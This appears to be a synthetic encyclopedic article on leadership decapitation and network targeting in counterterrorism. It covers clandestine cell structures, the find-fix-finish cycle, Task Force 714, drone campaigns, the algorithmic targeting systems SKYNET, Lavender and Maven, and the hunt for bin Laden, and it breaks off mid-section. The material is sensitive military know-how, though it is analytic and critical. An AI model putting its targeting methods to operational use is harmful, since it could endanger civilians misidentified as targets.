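# Network targeting and leadership decapitation in counterterrorism

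## What are network targeting and leadership decapitation?

Network targeting and leadership decapitation are two methods that states use against militant groups whose members hide among civilians. Leadership decapitation, or simply decapitation, is the killing or capture of a group's top leaders. Network targeting is the removal of many members, of any rank, chosen for their links and roles, such as a courier or the man who rents the safe houses. Armies, police forces and intelligence services have used both methods against terrorist groups, which attack civilians for political ends, and insurgents, who fight a government for power or territory. Many groups fit both descriptions.

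Leadership decapitation removes a group's leader and assumes that this one person holds the group together. Network targeting aims to remove members faster than the group can replace them. A group that loses thirty members a month and recruits forty is growing, even if each raid looks impressive. If losses rise to sixty, the group shrinks, and newer, less experienced members do more of the work. Decapitation can succeed in a single operation after years of failure, while network targeting needs a routine. The US military calls this routine the find, fix, finish cycle, in which each raid supplies leads for the next.

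In practice, network targeting and leadership decapitation overlap. The people officials call high-value targets, whose removal they expect to damage a group most, often rank well below its top leaders. The political scientist Jenna Jordan, in *Leadership Decapitation*, points out that most US drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia hit lower-level operatives, so much of what the public debates as decapitation is closer to network targeting. Researchers also disagree about who counts as a leader. Patrick Johnston, in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), includes only the most powerful figure or figures in a group, because outsiders cannot reliably rank everyone else. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objects that this choice may bias the results toward success and that it excludes the middle ranks the United States was targeting.

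Leadership decapitation is an old practice. In an earlier paper, *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Counterinsurgency*, Johnston reports that governments killed or captured top insurgent leaders in just under half of the counterinsurgency campaigns of the past two centuries. Some attempts failed. After the Mexican revolutionary Pancho Villa raided Columbus, New Mexico, in March 1916, General John Pershing led some 10,000 US troops into Mexico after him. They scattered many of his men but left in February 1917 without killing or capturing him. Israel has long killed individual opponents, notably after eleven members of its team were murdered at the 1972 Munich Olympics. In 1995 gunmen alleged to be Israeli agents killed Fathi Shaqaqi, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Johnston describes his death as a severe blow to the group. But Jordan cites four bus bombings, which killed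 more than fifty people, as retaliation for the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, chief bomb-maker of the Palestinian group Hamas. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States adopted the method on a far larger scale. Its 2006 counterterrorism strategy listed attacks on terrorist leaders as the first priority for action, and the country carried out 118 drone strikes in 2010 alone.

### How a clandestine network is built

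A clandestine network is a group whose members hide their identities, links and locations from the state. In *Understanding the Form, Function, and Logic of Clandestine Insurgent and Terrorist Networks* (2012), Derek Jones, a US Army Special Forces officer, describes the cell as the usual building block of these networks. A cell has a few members, sometimes just one, and a single function, which may be operations, intelligence or support. Members of an attack cell all know each other because they have to train and move together, while members of an intelligence cell may never meet and are linked only through the cell leader.

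Two or more cells under one leader form a branch, and branches answer to a core leadership. Branch leaders are middle managers who coordinate cells that don't know about each other, such as one that makes bombs and another that plants them. They may also keep a spare cell ready in case the police break up the first. The core sets the strategy and leaves tactics to local operatives. Such a structure can grow quickly. If each leader trains two more, five levels yield sixteen cell leaders with fifteen people above them.

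The cells rely on specialists and helpers such as forgers, explosives experts, doctors who treat the wounded after hours, and truckers with a legitimate reason to pass a checkpoint. Some of these people are much harder to replace than others. Jones notes that hired urban gunmen with little training are nicknamed "low-hanging fruit", whereas a trained specialist takes much longer to replace.

The cell structure survives through cut-outs, which are arrangements that let two members cooperate without meeting. A courier may carry a message, or the sender may leave it in a hollow tree and chalk a mark on a wall to show that it is there. A shopkeeper may hold a package until someone collects it. A captured member cannot betray people he has never met, so when members respect the cut-outs, a raid takes one cell and leaves investigators with no lead to the next. Network targeting depends on lapses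 in this practice. When members of different cells telephone each other directly, one arrest leads to a second and a third, and whole branches can fall.

Jones doubts that this progress amounts to much. A battalion commander back from Iraq told him in 2006 that whenever his unit removed a cell, a new one replaced it within a couple of weeks. Jones also cites an estimate that 80,000 insurgents were killed or captured in Iraq between 2003 and 2007, yet the insurgency still had people left to lose. He concludes that such networks can easily tolerate strikes on high-value individuals.

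Jones, an officer, bases that judgment on doctrine, history and a few striking remarks. He does not measure whether the replacement cells were as good as the old ones. Johnston makes the counterargument that small cells that barely communicate may survive, but they struggle to organize large or sophisticated attacks. Jones accepts that secrecy makes cells less efficient. He also distinguishes an open network, which recruits to replace its losses, from a closed one with fixed membership, like the team that carried out the September 11 attacks. Counterterrorism forces can wear down a closed network person by person. Jones complains that theorists mapped the hijackers' closed network and then recommended attacking open ones the same way.

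### Secrecy against control

Cut-outs help hide members from the police, but they also make it harder for leaders to supervise them. Jacob Shapiro examines this problem in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). Militant leaders want to control which targets are attacked and how much violence is used, since too much bloodshed can drive away supporters. Their operatives often want something else, and leaders can't go to court to enforce their orders. So they ask for reports and receipts, any of which an enemy can intercept or seize.

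Terrorist groups can produce a surprising amount of paperwork. *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013) describes spreadsheets in which leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq tracked the salaries of hundreds of fighters. Members of the Red Brigades, an Italian group of the 1970s and early 1980s, recalled spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. In 1973, Gerry Bradley, a Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) commander in Belfast, demanded daily reports on planned operations so that his units would not get in each other's way.

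Shapiro (2013), in *Models of Terrorist Organization*, puts the choice into a small model. A boss and an operative carry out two attacks in turn, each with a choice of two targets, and they may disagree about which target is better. Before each attack the boss can send an order, at a security cost *c* (the added risk that the state intercepts a courier, for example). Provided that the operative fears punishment enough to obey, and that the boss would really punish disobedience but spare an obedient operative, the boss sends the order for the first attack as long as

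*c* ≤ *ρ* × [*s* + *b* × (1 − *δ*(1 − *ρ*₂))]

Here *ρ* is the chance that the operative prefers the other target, *ρ*₂ is the chance that a replacement would also disagree, *b* is what the right target is worth to the boss, *s* is the loss from punishing someone, and the discount factor *δ* is how much the second attack counts today. If *b* = 10, *s* = 2, *δ* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.4 and *ρ*₂ = 0.2, the boss will accept a security loss of up to 3.2 to get his way, about a third of what the target is worth. If both the operative and the replacement are much less likely to disagree with him (*ρ* = 0.1, *ρ*₂ = 0.05), the limit drops to about 0.7, because he gains less from giving orders.

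Counterterrorism forces can hurt a group without catching anybody. If they make sending messages dangerous enough, the leader stops communicating and his operatives choose their own targets. This makes him safer but reduces his control. Whether it also makes the public safer depends on what the operatives already wanted to do.

Nobody can observe *c* or *ρ* in a real group, so the model can help us think about groups but can't forecast what they will do. Shapiro also draws on captured documents, several historical cases, and 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups. The hardest case for him is the IRA, which reorganized its military operations into cells between 1976 and 1979 and became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro concedes that this appears to contradict his framework, but answers that the IRA had adopted new organizational methods that terrorist groups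 rarely find. Marone (2014), reviewing the book, asks whether such methods are that rare. If they aren't, the trade-off is weaker than Shapiro maintains, and a well-organized group can have more of both.

### When the loss of a leader should hurt

Bryan Price, a US Army officer and political scientist, argues in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) that for decapitation to work, the leader must matter to the group's success and must be difficult to replace. Neither a gifted commander with trained deputies nor a figurehead whose work nobody will miss meets both conditions.

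Price thinks terrorist groups generally meet both conditions, for reasons that lie in what kind of organization they are:

- **They are violent.** Shared danger makes a group cohesive, and cohesive groups take a change of leader badly. Their leaders have no legal authority and must get people to risk their lives, so they lean on charisma, which a deputy does not inherit along with the job.
- **They are clandestine.** Written procedures would help a successor, but they would also help the police. Leaders fear their own followers as well. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, prepared nobody to command in his absence. Abu Nidal, head of a Palestinian group, had 170 suspected traitors among his own followers murdered in a single night.
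- **They are values-based.** People follow for a cause, and somebody has to make the cause compelling. When Japanese police arrested the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, a sect with an intricate doctrine of his own making, the group went on to lose more than 90 percent of its members.

Price contrasts terrorist groups with drug cartels, which are also violent and clandestine. Money attracts a steady supply of successors to cartel leaders, and the cocaine trade continued after a US and Colombian operation killed the trafficker Pablo Escobar in 1993. In *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, a policy brief for International Security, Price adds that any one of these traits alone is unlikely to bring a group down when it loses its leader, but that the combination makes it vulnerable.

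Jordan disputes Price's argument about each of the three traits. She writes that Price never defines charisma, and that a group can turn a founder's personal authority into rules and offices that outlast him. Some clandestine groups, including al-Qaeda in Iraq, do build bureaucracies. Some also pay their members, which makes them less different from cartels than Price supposes. Her most damaging point is that if every terrorist group has all three traits, the theory predicts that decapitation will succeed nearly everywhere and cannot explain why some groups collapse after losing a leader while others are barely affected.

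Shapiro's spreadsheets support her argument. Price expects leaders to avoid keeping written records, but many of them kept such records. Files that help the police find a leader may also help his successor run the group, so the leaders who are easiest to catch could also be among the easiest to replace.

### What counts as success

Studies of decapitation often disagree because they measure different things. "It works" can mean any of these:

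- The group ends. Price measures how long groups last; an earlier study by Jordan asked whether a group was gone within two years of losing its leader.
- The war ends, or the government wins it. Johnston tests these as separate outcomes.
- Attacks become less frequent.
- Attacks become less deadly, which can happen while their number stays the same.
- Plots slip. Leaders who spend their days hiding have less time to plan, but an attack that comes in October instead of March looks like any other attack in the data.

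The same case can be a success by one measure and a failure by another. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, lost nine in ten of its members but survived under a new name. The political scientist Asfandyar Mir, a guest on the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Leadership Targeting and Drones* (2024), prefers to think about managing a threat that will probably never end, rather than about victory or defeat. By that standard, delaying a plot is worthwhile.

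Price and Jordan also disagree about how long to wait before judging whether decapitation worked. Price considers a two-year limit too strict and compares decapitation to chemotherapy, which makes the patient feel worse before it helps. Jordan answers that if a group collapses ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have caused its end. Both points are reasonable, because a longer window captures slow effects but also makes it harder to rule out other causes. Counting attacks instead is also difficult, since the Global Terrorism Database, a standard source, attributes 36 percent of its attacks to unknown groups.

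Comparing the months before and after a leader's removal can make the removal look more effective or more harmful than it was, whichever outcome is measured. Johnston explains that militant leaders tend to be captured or killed at key junctures, when the government may already be more likely to win or to lose. Suppose a group is collapsing. Its members desert, its attacks decline, and a deserter tells the police where the leader sleeps. Attacks keep declining after the arrest, so the arrest appears to have caused a collapse that was already under way and had made it possible. Now suppose a group is growing, and its leader travels more and gives more orders while the government intensifies its search for him. If he is killed during an escalation that would have continued anyway, his death appears to have provoked it.

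Johnston's remedy is to compare what follows successful attempts on leaders with what follows failed ones, using data on 118 attempts in 90 campaigns. In every case the government had found a leader worth striking and had tried, so if luck decides which attempts succeed, the failed attempts show roughly what would have happened had the others failed too. He found that the usual predictors of success in counterinsurgency generally did not predict which attempts would succeed. Jordan replies that a group that survived a failed attempt may have lost leaders in other attempts, and that a fair test also needs groups that never lost a leader. The comparison also isolates the effect of removing a leader, so it leaves out any effects the hunt had already had. For example, a leader who survives an attempt may stop using the telephone, and his group may suffer for it, as Shapiro's trade-off implies.

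## How does the find, fix, finish cycle work?

The full find, fix, finish cycle has six steps: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze and disseminate. The US military abbreviates this to F3EAD, or to F3EA without the last step. *F3EAD* (Faint and Harris, 2012), written by two US Army majors, describes how special operations forces used the steps in Iraq and Afghanistan, and says that units often skip or shorten steps to keep up with events.

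### From a lead to a raid

**Find** begins with a start point, which is anything analysts can watch, such as a name, a phone number or a building. Most start points come from informants, intercepted calls and earlier raids. Intelligence staff and raiders choose among them according to the commander's priorities, and the step ends with a target worth assigning an aircraft to watch. Aircraft are poor at finding targets unaided. Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell explain in *Employing ISR* (2008) that a drone's camera has a narrow field of view, so it can watch a house well but can't search a city. A bad start point undermines everything built on it. In *Target Practice* (2017), an account of his service with a special operations task force in western Iraq, Lindsay warns that informants accuse men to settle grudges or invent stories for money.

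To **fix** a target is to establish his identity and location precisely enough to act. No single kind of intelligence does this well. A phone's signal can reveal where the handset is but not who is carrying it. A camera can follow a man without identifying him, and an informant may know what he is planning but not where he will sleep that night. Analysts therefore check each source against the others.

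The force also watches its targets for a long time. Flynn and his co-authors recommend massed surveillance, which means concentrating aircraft on a few targets and leaving other units without them. They measure surveillance in orbits, where one orbit is one aircraft over a target around the clock, and consider three orbits best practice for a set of targets that the force is about to raid. With three, one camera can stay on a house while another follows a car that leaves it.

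Days of watching produce a "pattern of life", a record of where a person sleeps, whom he visits and when he travels. Analysts who had watched a man long enough could recognize his walk, his clothes and the way he parked. Every stop he made gave them another address to investigate. The surveillance of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, took more than 600 hours, and the airstrike that killed him in 2006 was a small part of the work. But a target may slip away while analysts are still learning about his friends.

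The **finish** is the raid, airstrike or arrest. A force goes in once it knows the target's location and has a trigger, such as a known phone coming on at a known address. It may find nobody there, which soldiers call a dry hole, or the wrong man. It may also kill someone who could have talked. Flynn and his co-authors write that capture was normally preferred for this reason.

### What the raid is for

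**Exploitation** means getting intelligence from captured people, papers, phones and computers. It starts at the site of the raid, where troops question people and search their pockets. Detainees and seized items then go to a base, and some material goes on to national agencies with better laboratories. Faint and Harris list four uses for the results: protecting troops, choosing new targets, tracing where bomb parts came from and convicting prisoners in court.

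Older targeting methods treated the finish as the main effort. F3EAD instead emphasizes exploitation, analysis, and dissemination, because the finish removes one person while a captured phone may lead to several more. Exploitation fails when a detainee lies or knows nothing, or when it takes too long. Once a man's associates hear that he is missing, they can change their phones and move house, so a phone number that would have justified a raid may be useless within days.

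In the **analysis** step, staff in the country or back in the United States combine the new material with what they already hold and decide what it means. This gives them a new start point, or a better picture of how the group raises money or makes bombs. A shared phone number is weak evidence, however, because someone who makes deliveries calls many people and can look like a suspect on a chart of calls. Lindsay cites a case from Afghanistan in which a special operations unit mistook a local political operative's name for an insurgent's alias, followed telephone intercepts and attacked an election convoy.

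To **disseminate** is to pass the results to everyone who could use them, including ordinary army units, allies and police. Faint and Harris argue that this step needs its own letter in the acronym, because units that don't treat sharing as a separate duty tend to keep intelligence to themselves. Some officers thought the step too obvious to need one. Before sharing a report, agencies often disguise its source, for example by presenting a phone intercept as an agent's report. An analyst who sees both versions could then count one source as two.

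### How Task Force 714 sped up the cycle

Task Force 714 was the main US counterterrorism force in Iraq, and General Stanley McChrystal took command of it in 2003. Its units had trained for hostage rescues and other rare, carefully planned missions, but in Iraq they faced a large insurgency. *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz, 2018), which draws on interviews with the task force's commanders, reports that the force carried out 18 raids in August 2004. Insurgents were then carrying out roughly 600 significant attacks a week, and McChrystal recalled that the raids, however good, "couldn't make a dent".

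Much of the delay came from handoffs between organizations. One agency might find and fix a man, then pass the case to a military unit that knew little about him, and the papers the raiders seized might go to a third organization. McChrystal responded with a joint interagency task force that brought the raiding units together with staff from the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and others. He also sent liaison officers to partner agencies. Commanders stopped deciding everything at the top, because a target could be gone before the order arrived.

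Flynn, the task force's intelligence chief from 2004, and his co-authors describe how this worked in the operations center. Video analysts sat near the people who would order the raid. They could rewind the footage to check whether a man at a door was the one they had been following, while colleagues elsewhere kept watching the live picture. The staff decided together whether to raid, call an airstrike, bring in another aircraft or keep waiting. Interrogators worked closely with analysts, so a detainee's answer could redirect an aircraft.

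The task force went from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 a month by August 2006, and Shultz reports that it kept up that pace into 2009. That growth is about 12 percent a month, since 18 × 1.124²⁴ ≈ 300. If every raid came from a lead found in a raid one month earlier, each raid had to yield about 1.12 usable leads. At 0.9 leads per raid, the number of raids would have fallen to one or two a month by August 2006.

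How quickly leads turn into raids matters as much as how many leads each raid yields. If leads turn into raids within a week instead of a month, 1.03 leads per raid are enough for the same growth. The real figures are unknown. Informants and intercepts also supplied leads, so the raids themselves needed to yield fewer, and a shortage of helicopters or crews can limit the number of raids even when there are plenty of leads. Once the task force had reached 300 raids a month, one lead per raid was enough to maintain that rate.

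The effect of all this activity on al-Qaeda in Iraq depended on how quickly and how well the group could replace the people it lost. McChrystal aimed to hit its middle managers "faster than they could replace them" and to leave younger, less experienced people in their jobs.

In an invented example, a network has 200 middle managers and can promote or recruit up to 20 new ones a month. One raid in ten removes a manager, while the others catch minor figures or nobody.

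| Raids a month | Managers lost a month | Managers left after a year | Average time in the job at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 | 200 | about 9 years |
| 200 | 20 | 200 | 10 months |
| 300 | 30 | 80 | under 7 months |

At 200 raids a month, the network stays the same size, but its managers last ten months instead of nine years, which gives them little time to learn to make bombs or run accounts. At 300 raids a month, the network shrinks, unless anger at the raids raises recruitment from 20 people a month to 30. The raids may also become less productive as they remove the careless managers and leave the careful ones.

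Admiral William McRaven, McChrystal's deputy and later his successor, told Shultz that the task force did track replacement. It measured how far a bomb-making unit's output fell after a series of raids and how long the unit took to recover, then raided it again. McChrystal conceded that nobody knew the total number of managers, so the task force could not say what share of the network it had removed. Shultz's evidence comes largely from the men who ran the campaign, and scholars still dispute how much the campaign contributed to the later decline of al-Qaeda in Iraq.

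### Where the cycle slows

The task force in Iraq had bases near its targets, many aircraft and the freedom to take prisoners. US forces hunting militants in Yemen and Somalia had far fewer nearby bases and aircraft, and much less freedom to take prisoners. The Pentagon's Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR) Task Force studied their operations from January 2011 to June 2012. The Intercept published two leaked versions of the results.

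The most obvious difficulty in Yemen and Somalia was distance. According to the ISR Task Force's *Small Footprint Operations 5/13* (2015), 80 percent of targets in Iraq were within 150 kilometers of base. The places US forces watched in Yemen were an average of 471 kilometers from the airfield in Djibouti, and those in Somalia were an average of 1,065 kilometers from it. Aircraft spent about half their flying time getting there and back.

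Yemen had an average of 2.9 surveillance orbits for more than three operating areas. Flynn and his co-authors would have put that many over a single set of targets. When a strike was near, commanders moved at least one orbit to support it and lost sight of the people it had been watching. Analysts called this a "blink", and afterward they had to start looking for those people again.

The way operations ended did more damage, because about three quarters of them ended in a killing, usually by airstrike, with no one on the ground afterward to collect a phone or question a survivor. The longer version, the ISR Task Force's *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015), compares the sources behind target files. In Iraq in 2007, interrogations and captured documents supplied most of the names, locations and phone numbers, and troops often acted on them within days. In Yemen and Somalia, analysts relied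 mostly on intercepts, many from foreign partners, and on CIA informants, which provided older and less specific information. Acting on a target there took months or years, and the study cites the missing intelligence as the most significant reason for delay.

Some of the delay came from rules the U.S. government had set. The president had to approve each target, and the approval lasted 60 days. A strike then required a low risk to civilians and near certainty that the target was present, based on two kinds of intelligence with no contradictory evidence. The task force, the regional command and the host government could each block the strike.

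These obstacles added up in the hunt for Objective Peckham, the military's name for a man who had moved between Britain and Somalia. A strike on him failed in June 2011 because of a malfunctioning aircraft and problems with approvals and command arrangements. Analysts found him again on January 12, 2012, and followed his vehicle, but nobody fired. A strike killed him nine days later. The surveillance log includes a description of an adult with heavy strides and a slight limp, the kind of detail that pattern-of-life analysis depends on.

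The study came from an office that set requirements for surveillance, so it unsurprisingly recommended more aircraft and better sensors. It also recommended more captures through local partner forces, which its evidence better supports. Extra cameras would shorten the fix, but killing targets would still make it impossible to question them.

### Raids that confirmed their own assumptions

Units can also run the cycle quickly and learn very little from it. Lindsay served in 2007 and 2008 as a naval reservist at the headquarters of a task force in Anbar province, western Iraq. The task force had about 400 people and was built around Navy SEALs, the US Navy's commandos. In six months it carried out more than 200 raids and took more than 300 prisoners. By then Anbar was calmer than at any time since the war began, and the much larger Marine force there was concentrating on security and reconstruction,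 but the SEALs could choose their own missions and preferred raids.

That preference shaped what they learned. The SEALs who ran the informants had little training in it and asked mostly about suspected insurgents. Informants also talked about local politics, but that information stayed in a separate computer system or was never written down. Analysts therefore knew a lot about whom to raid and hardly anything about whether a raid was a good idea.

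In practice, the units picked names from old lists, informants and tips from the Marines, and headquarters approved them afterward. In theory, headquarters was supposed to decide which parts of the insurgency mattered, and its units would then look for the people who ran them. Headquarters kept a top-ten list divided evenly among its three units to avoid any appearance of favoritism. The longer a unit pursued someone, the more important he seemed, because of the effort already spent on him.

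Each later step could have exposed a mistake, but seldom did:

- Units tended to submit their plans at the last minute, when refusing was hardest. Commanders were likelier to turn down a raid because it endangered Americans than because the intelligence was weak.
- The SEALs treated exploitation as cleaning up. Interrogators stayed on base, and slow results rarely got back to the team that had seized the material.
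- When a prisoner had nothing to say, the SEALs often blamed the interrogator. They did not like to consider that they might have detained an innocent man.
- The spreadsheet that tracked missions had no column for the target's name, so nobody could easily check how often a raid caught the person it was meant to catch.

The men at the top of the target list when Lindsay arrived were still there when he left. He suspects that the raids had little effect on al-Qaeda in Iraq and worries that they drove angry relatives toward the insurgency.

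Lindsay acknowledges his bias. His job was to promote alternatives to raiding, often without success, and he could not measure how the raids affected politics in Anbar. His unit also had far fewer resources than McChrystal's command, which put trained interrogators on its raids. His account is therefore weak evidence about Task Force 714, but much better evidence that a unit can repeat the cycle hundreds of times without finding out whether it is working. Keith Dear complained similarly, in a comment under Faint and Harris's article, that because the cycle feeds itself, it keeps running even when it under-delivers.

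### Automated target selection

Software can now do part of the finding. But militants are rare, and even a test that is seldom wrong about any one person will produce many false alarms when applied to a whole country.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications for the United States. In the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a leaked set of slides dated June 2012, analysts asked whether software could pick out al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from how they used their phones, without knowing whom they called. In a companion presentation, the SKYNET team listed habits that it scored, such as taking only incoming calls, swapping SIM cards, switching the phone off often and visiting particular places repeatedly.

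The analysts had seven known courier phones. They hid each one in turn, trained a program on the other six and on 100,000 phones picked at random, and checked whether it could find the hidden one. They assumed all the random phones belonged to innocent people. When they set the program to catch half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 99,000 of the about 55 million phone identifiers the NSA had to search. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the same figure. The number of people would be somewhat lower, since one person can have several phones.

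Nobody has published the number of real couriers. If they had 1,000 phones among them, the program would flag 500 of those along with 99,000 false alarms, so about one flagged phone in 200 would belong to a courier. The NSA's analysts later added training examples from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent. At that rate there would be 4,400 false alarms, and about one flagged phone in ten would belong to a courier. However, the analysts had kept only phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, so they chose the extra examples partly for the trait the program was supposed to detect.

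Seven phones are very few to test anything on. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the program. The headline goes further than the slides, which describe preliminary results and do not show that anyone died because of a score. Popular Science points out that outsiders don't know whether the NSA later refined the program or dropped it. A program that shrinks the search more than 500-fold and keeps half the couriers could be quite useful for choosing phones to study more closely, but using its results as a list of people to kill, with little checking between the find and the finish, would be a disaster.

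The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, is about how thoroughly people checked targets. Citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'* that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight and a permissive policy on civilian deaths. The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

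Both sides agree that the system helped to organize information about suspects. They disagree about whether a person then did any real work, and outsiders have no records that would settle the question. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak in the German outlet netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violates the laws of war. Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that such tools made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

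The United States has gone furthest in joining the steps. Its Project Maven began in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the project's main product, a program built by Palantir. The program gathers drone video, satellite pictures, intercepts and other data on one map and draws boxes around possible targets. The user can pick one, compare the aircraft that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Users can also ask questions about the data in ordinary English through a language model, which was Anthropic's Claude until 2026.

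In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. Exercises are easier than war, but the saving would still be very large even if a real war required several times as many soldiers. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

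In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Task Force 714 had carried out 300 raids in a month. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because air strikes on a state's command posts capture no prisoners or phones and so provide little intelligence for finding the next targets.

Faster targeting did not prevent terrible errors. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that the building was once part of a military complex. Neither source establishes whether Maven selected the school as a target. If planners relied on an old record of the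 site, faster software would only have made the mistake happen sooner. Defense One (2026) argues, in a criticism Lindsay would recognize, that Maven improves tactics without any causal link between the targets and the aims of the war.

The 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, raises doubts about CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor. During the raid, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the occupants as three farm laborers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's account.

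Somalia allows a rough comparison of US strikes before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records from the monitoring group Airwars, which counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, so most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Shabibi acknowledges that other things also changed, including President Trump's declaration, shortly before Maven arrived, that part of Somalia was an area of active hostilities, where looser rules applied. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

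## How was Osama bin Laden found, and what did his death change?

Osama bin Laden founded al-Qaeda in 1988 and led it when its members carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001. He then hid from the United States for almost ten years. A bad lead mattered little to Task Force 714, because its next raid was only hours away. The team hunting bin Laden had only one target, and for most of the search it didn't know where he was. It found him by looking for the courier who carried his letters.

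### From Tora Bora to Abbottabad

By December 2001, US forces had tracked bin Laden to Tora Bora, a cave complex in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. He escaped during a battle that lasted weeks and, according to the 9/11 Memorial Museum's *Revealed*, left no trace. The search then turned to the people around him.

Couriers were the obvious weak point. Bin Laden allowed no telephones near him, so the NSA had nothing to intercept. According to an Associated Press story that Arab News carried in May 2011, he kept his address even from senior commanders. He still sent them messages, though, and somebody had to carry them. The CIA knew this early on, but it was guessing that a courier would lead to the house, because a careful man could have put several intermediaries between himself and the recipients.

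Prisoners soon mentioned an associate who went by Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. The name means roughly "father of Ahmed, the Kuwaiti" and was of little help in finding him. In March 2003 Pakistani authorities captured Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the September 11 attacks. He eventually admitted knowing al-Kuwaiti but denied that the man had anything to do with al-Qaeda. The Senate Intelligence Committee recounts that in January 2004 authorities in Iraqi Kurdistan captured the operative Hassan Ghul. He told the CIA that al-Kuwaiti was a courier and was close to Abu Faraj al-Libi, who had replaced Mohammed as operational commander.

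The CIA took custody of al-Libi in May 2005. He admitted receiving word through a courier, but he invented a name for the man and insisted that he had never heard of al-Kuwaiti. The CIA took this as confirmation that al-Kuwaiti mattered. Someone who really didn't know al-Kuwaiti would also have denied knowing him, but Ghul had already described the two men as close, which suggested that al-Libi had chosen to lie about al-Kuwaiti in particular. If Ghul was wrong, the CIA may have been reading meaning into an honest answer.

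According to Time's *Abu Ahmad*, officials told CNN that they had identified the courier in 2007. He was Ibrahim Saeed Ahmed, a Pakistani born in Kuwait. Officials still did not know where he was or whether he was alive. A prisoner at Guantánamo Bay had described Ahmed dying in his arms after the invasion of Afghanistan.

In mid-2010, Ahmed spoke by telephone with someone whose calls US intelligence was already monitoring. He took care to be away from the hideout when they spoke, but the call allowed officials to locate and watch him. That August he led them to a walled compound in Abbottabad, a town about 35 miles north of Islamabad.

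US intelligence took about five years to get from the courier's nickname to his real name, and three more to get from his name to the telephone call. It then found the house within a few months. More surveillance aircraft would not have shortened the first eight years, because there was nowhere to send them.

### A house that nobody left

The CIA had expected a small house from which it could follow the courier to bin Laden. *The Compound* (CIA, 2022), a set of declassified notes, describes a property worth about $1 million whose two registered owners had no visible income. It had double entry gates, opaque windows and walls up to 18 feet high, topped with barbed wire. Even a third-floor terrace with a fine view was walled off. The property had no telephone or internet line, and the residents burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection.

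The best evidence that bin Laden lived in the compound was the presence of a third family, besides the courier's and his brother's, whose makeup matched what analysts expected of bin Laden's. They never went out, and the neighbors did not know they existed. A man whom analysts called the Pacer often walked in a covered part of the grounds, but nobody could identify him.

US officials had known about the house for years, according to the Associated Press, but had not looked at it more closely because it had no heavily armed guards. They had always assumed that bin Laden would have them.

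Most of the clues also fitted other explanations. A drug dealer, a different terrorist or a rich recluse might also want high walls and no telephone line. How strongly the clues pointed to bin Laden depended partly on how analysts combined them. To use invented figures, suppose that before anyone examined the house, the chance that the courier lived with bin Laden was one in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the walls, the missing telephone line and the burned rubbish were each three times as likely if bin Laden was there as if he wasn't, and the hidden family was ten times as likely. An analyst who treats all four as separate clues multiplies the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 and gets 30 to 1, or about 97 percent. But the first three may all be signs that somebody was hiding, and an analyst who counts them as one clue multiplies by 3 × 10 and gets about 77 percent. Two competent analysts with the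 same facts could therefore disagree by 20 points.

### Deciding without certainty

In spring 2011, officials disagreed widely about whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. They discussed the question in roughly 40 intelligence reviews and several meetings with President Barack Obama. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the estimates from journalists' accounts of a meeting in March. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 percent, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60 percent. Most estimates were around 80 percent, and a few were as low as 40 or 30 percent. Obama complained that the numbers disguised uncertainty instead of giving him useful information, and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

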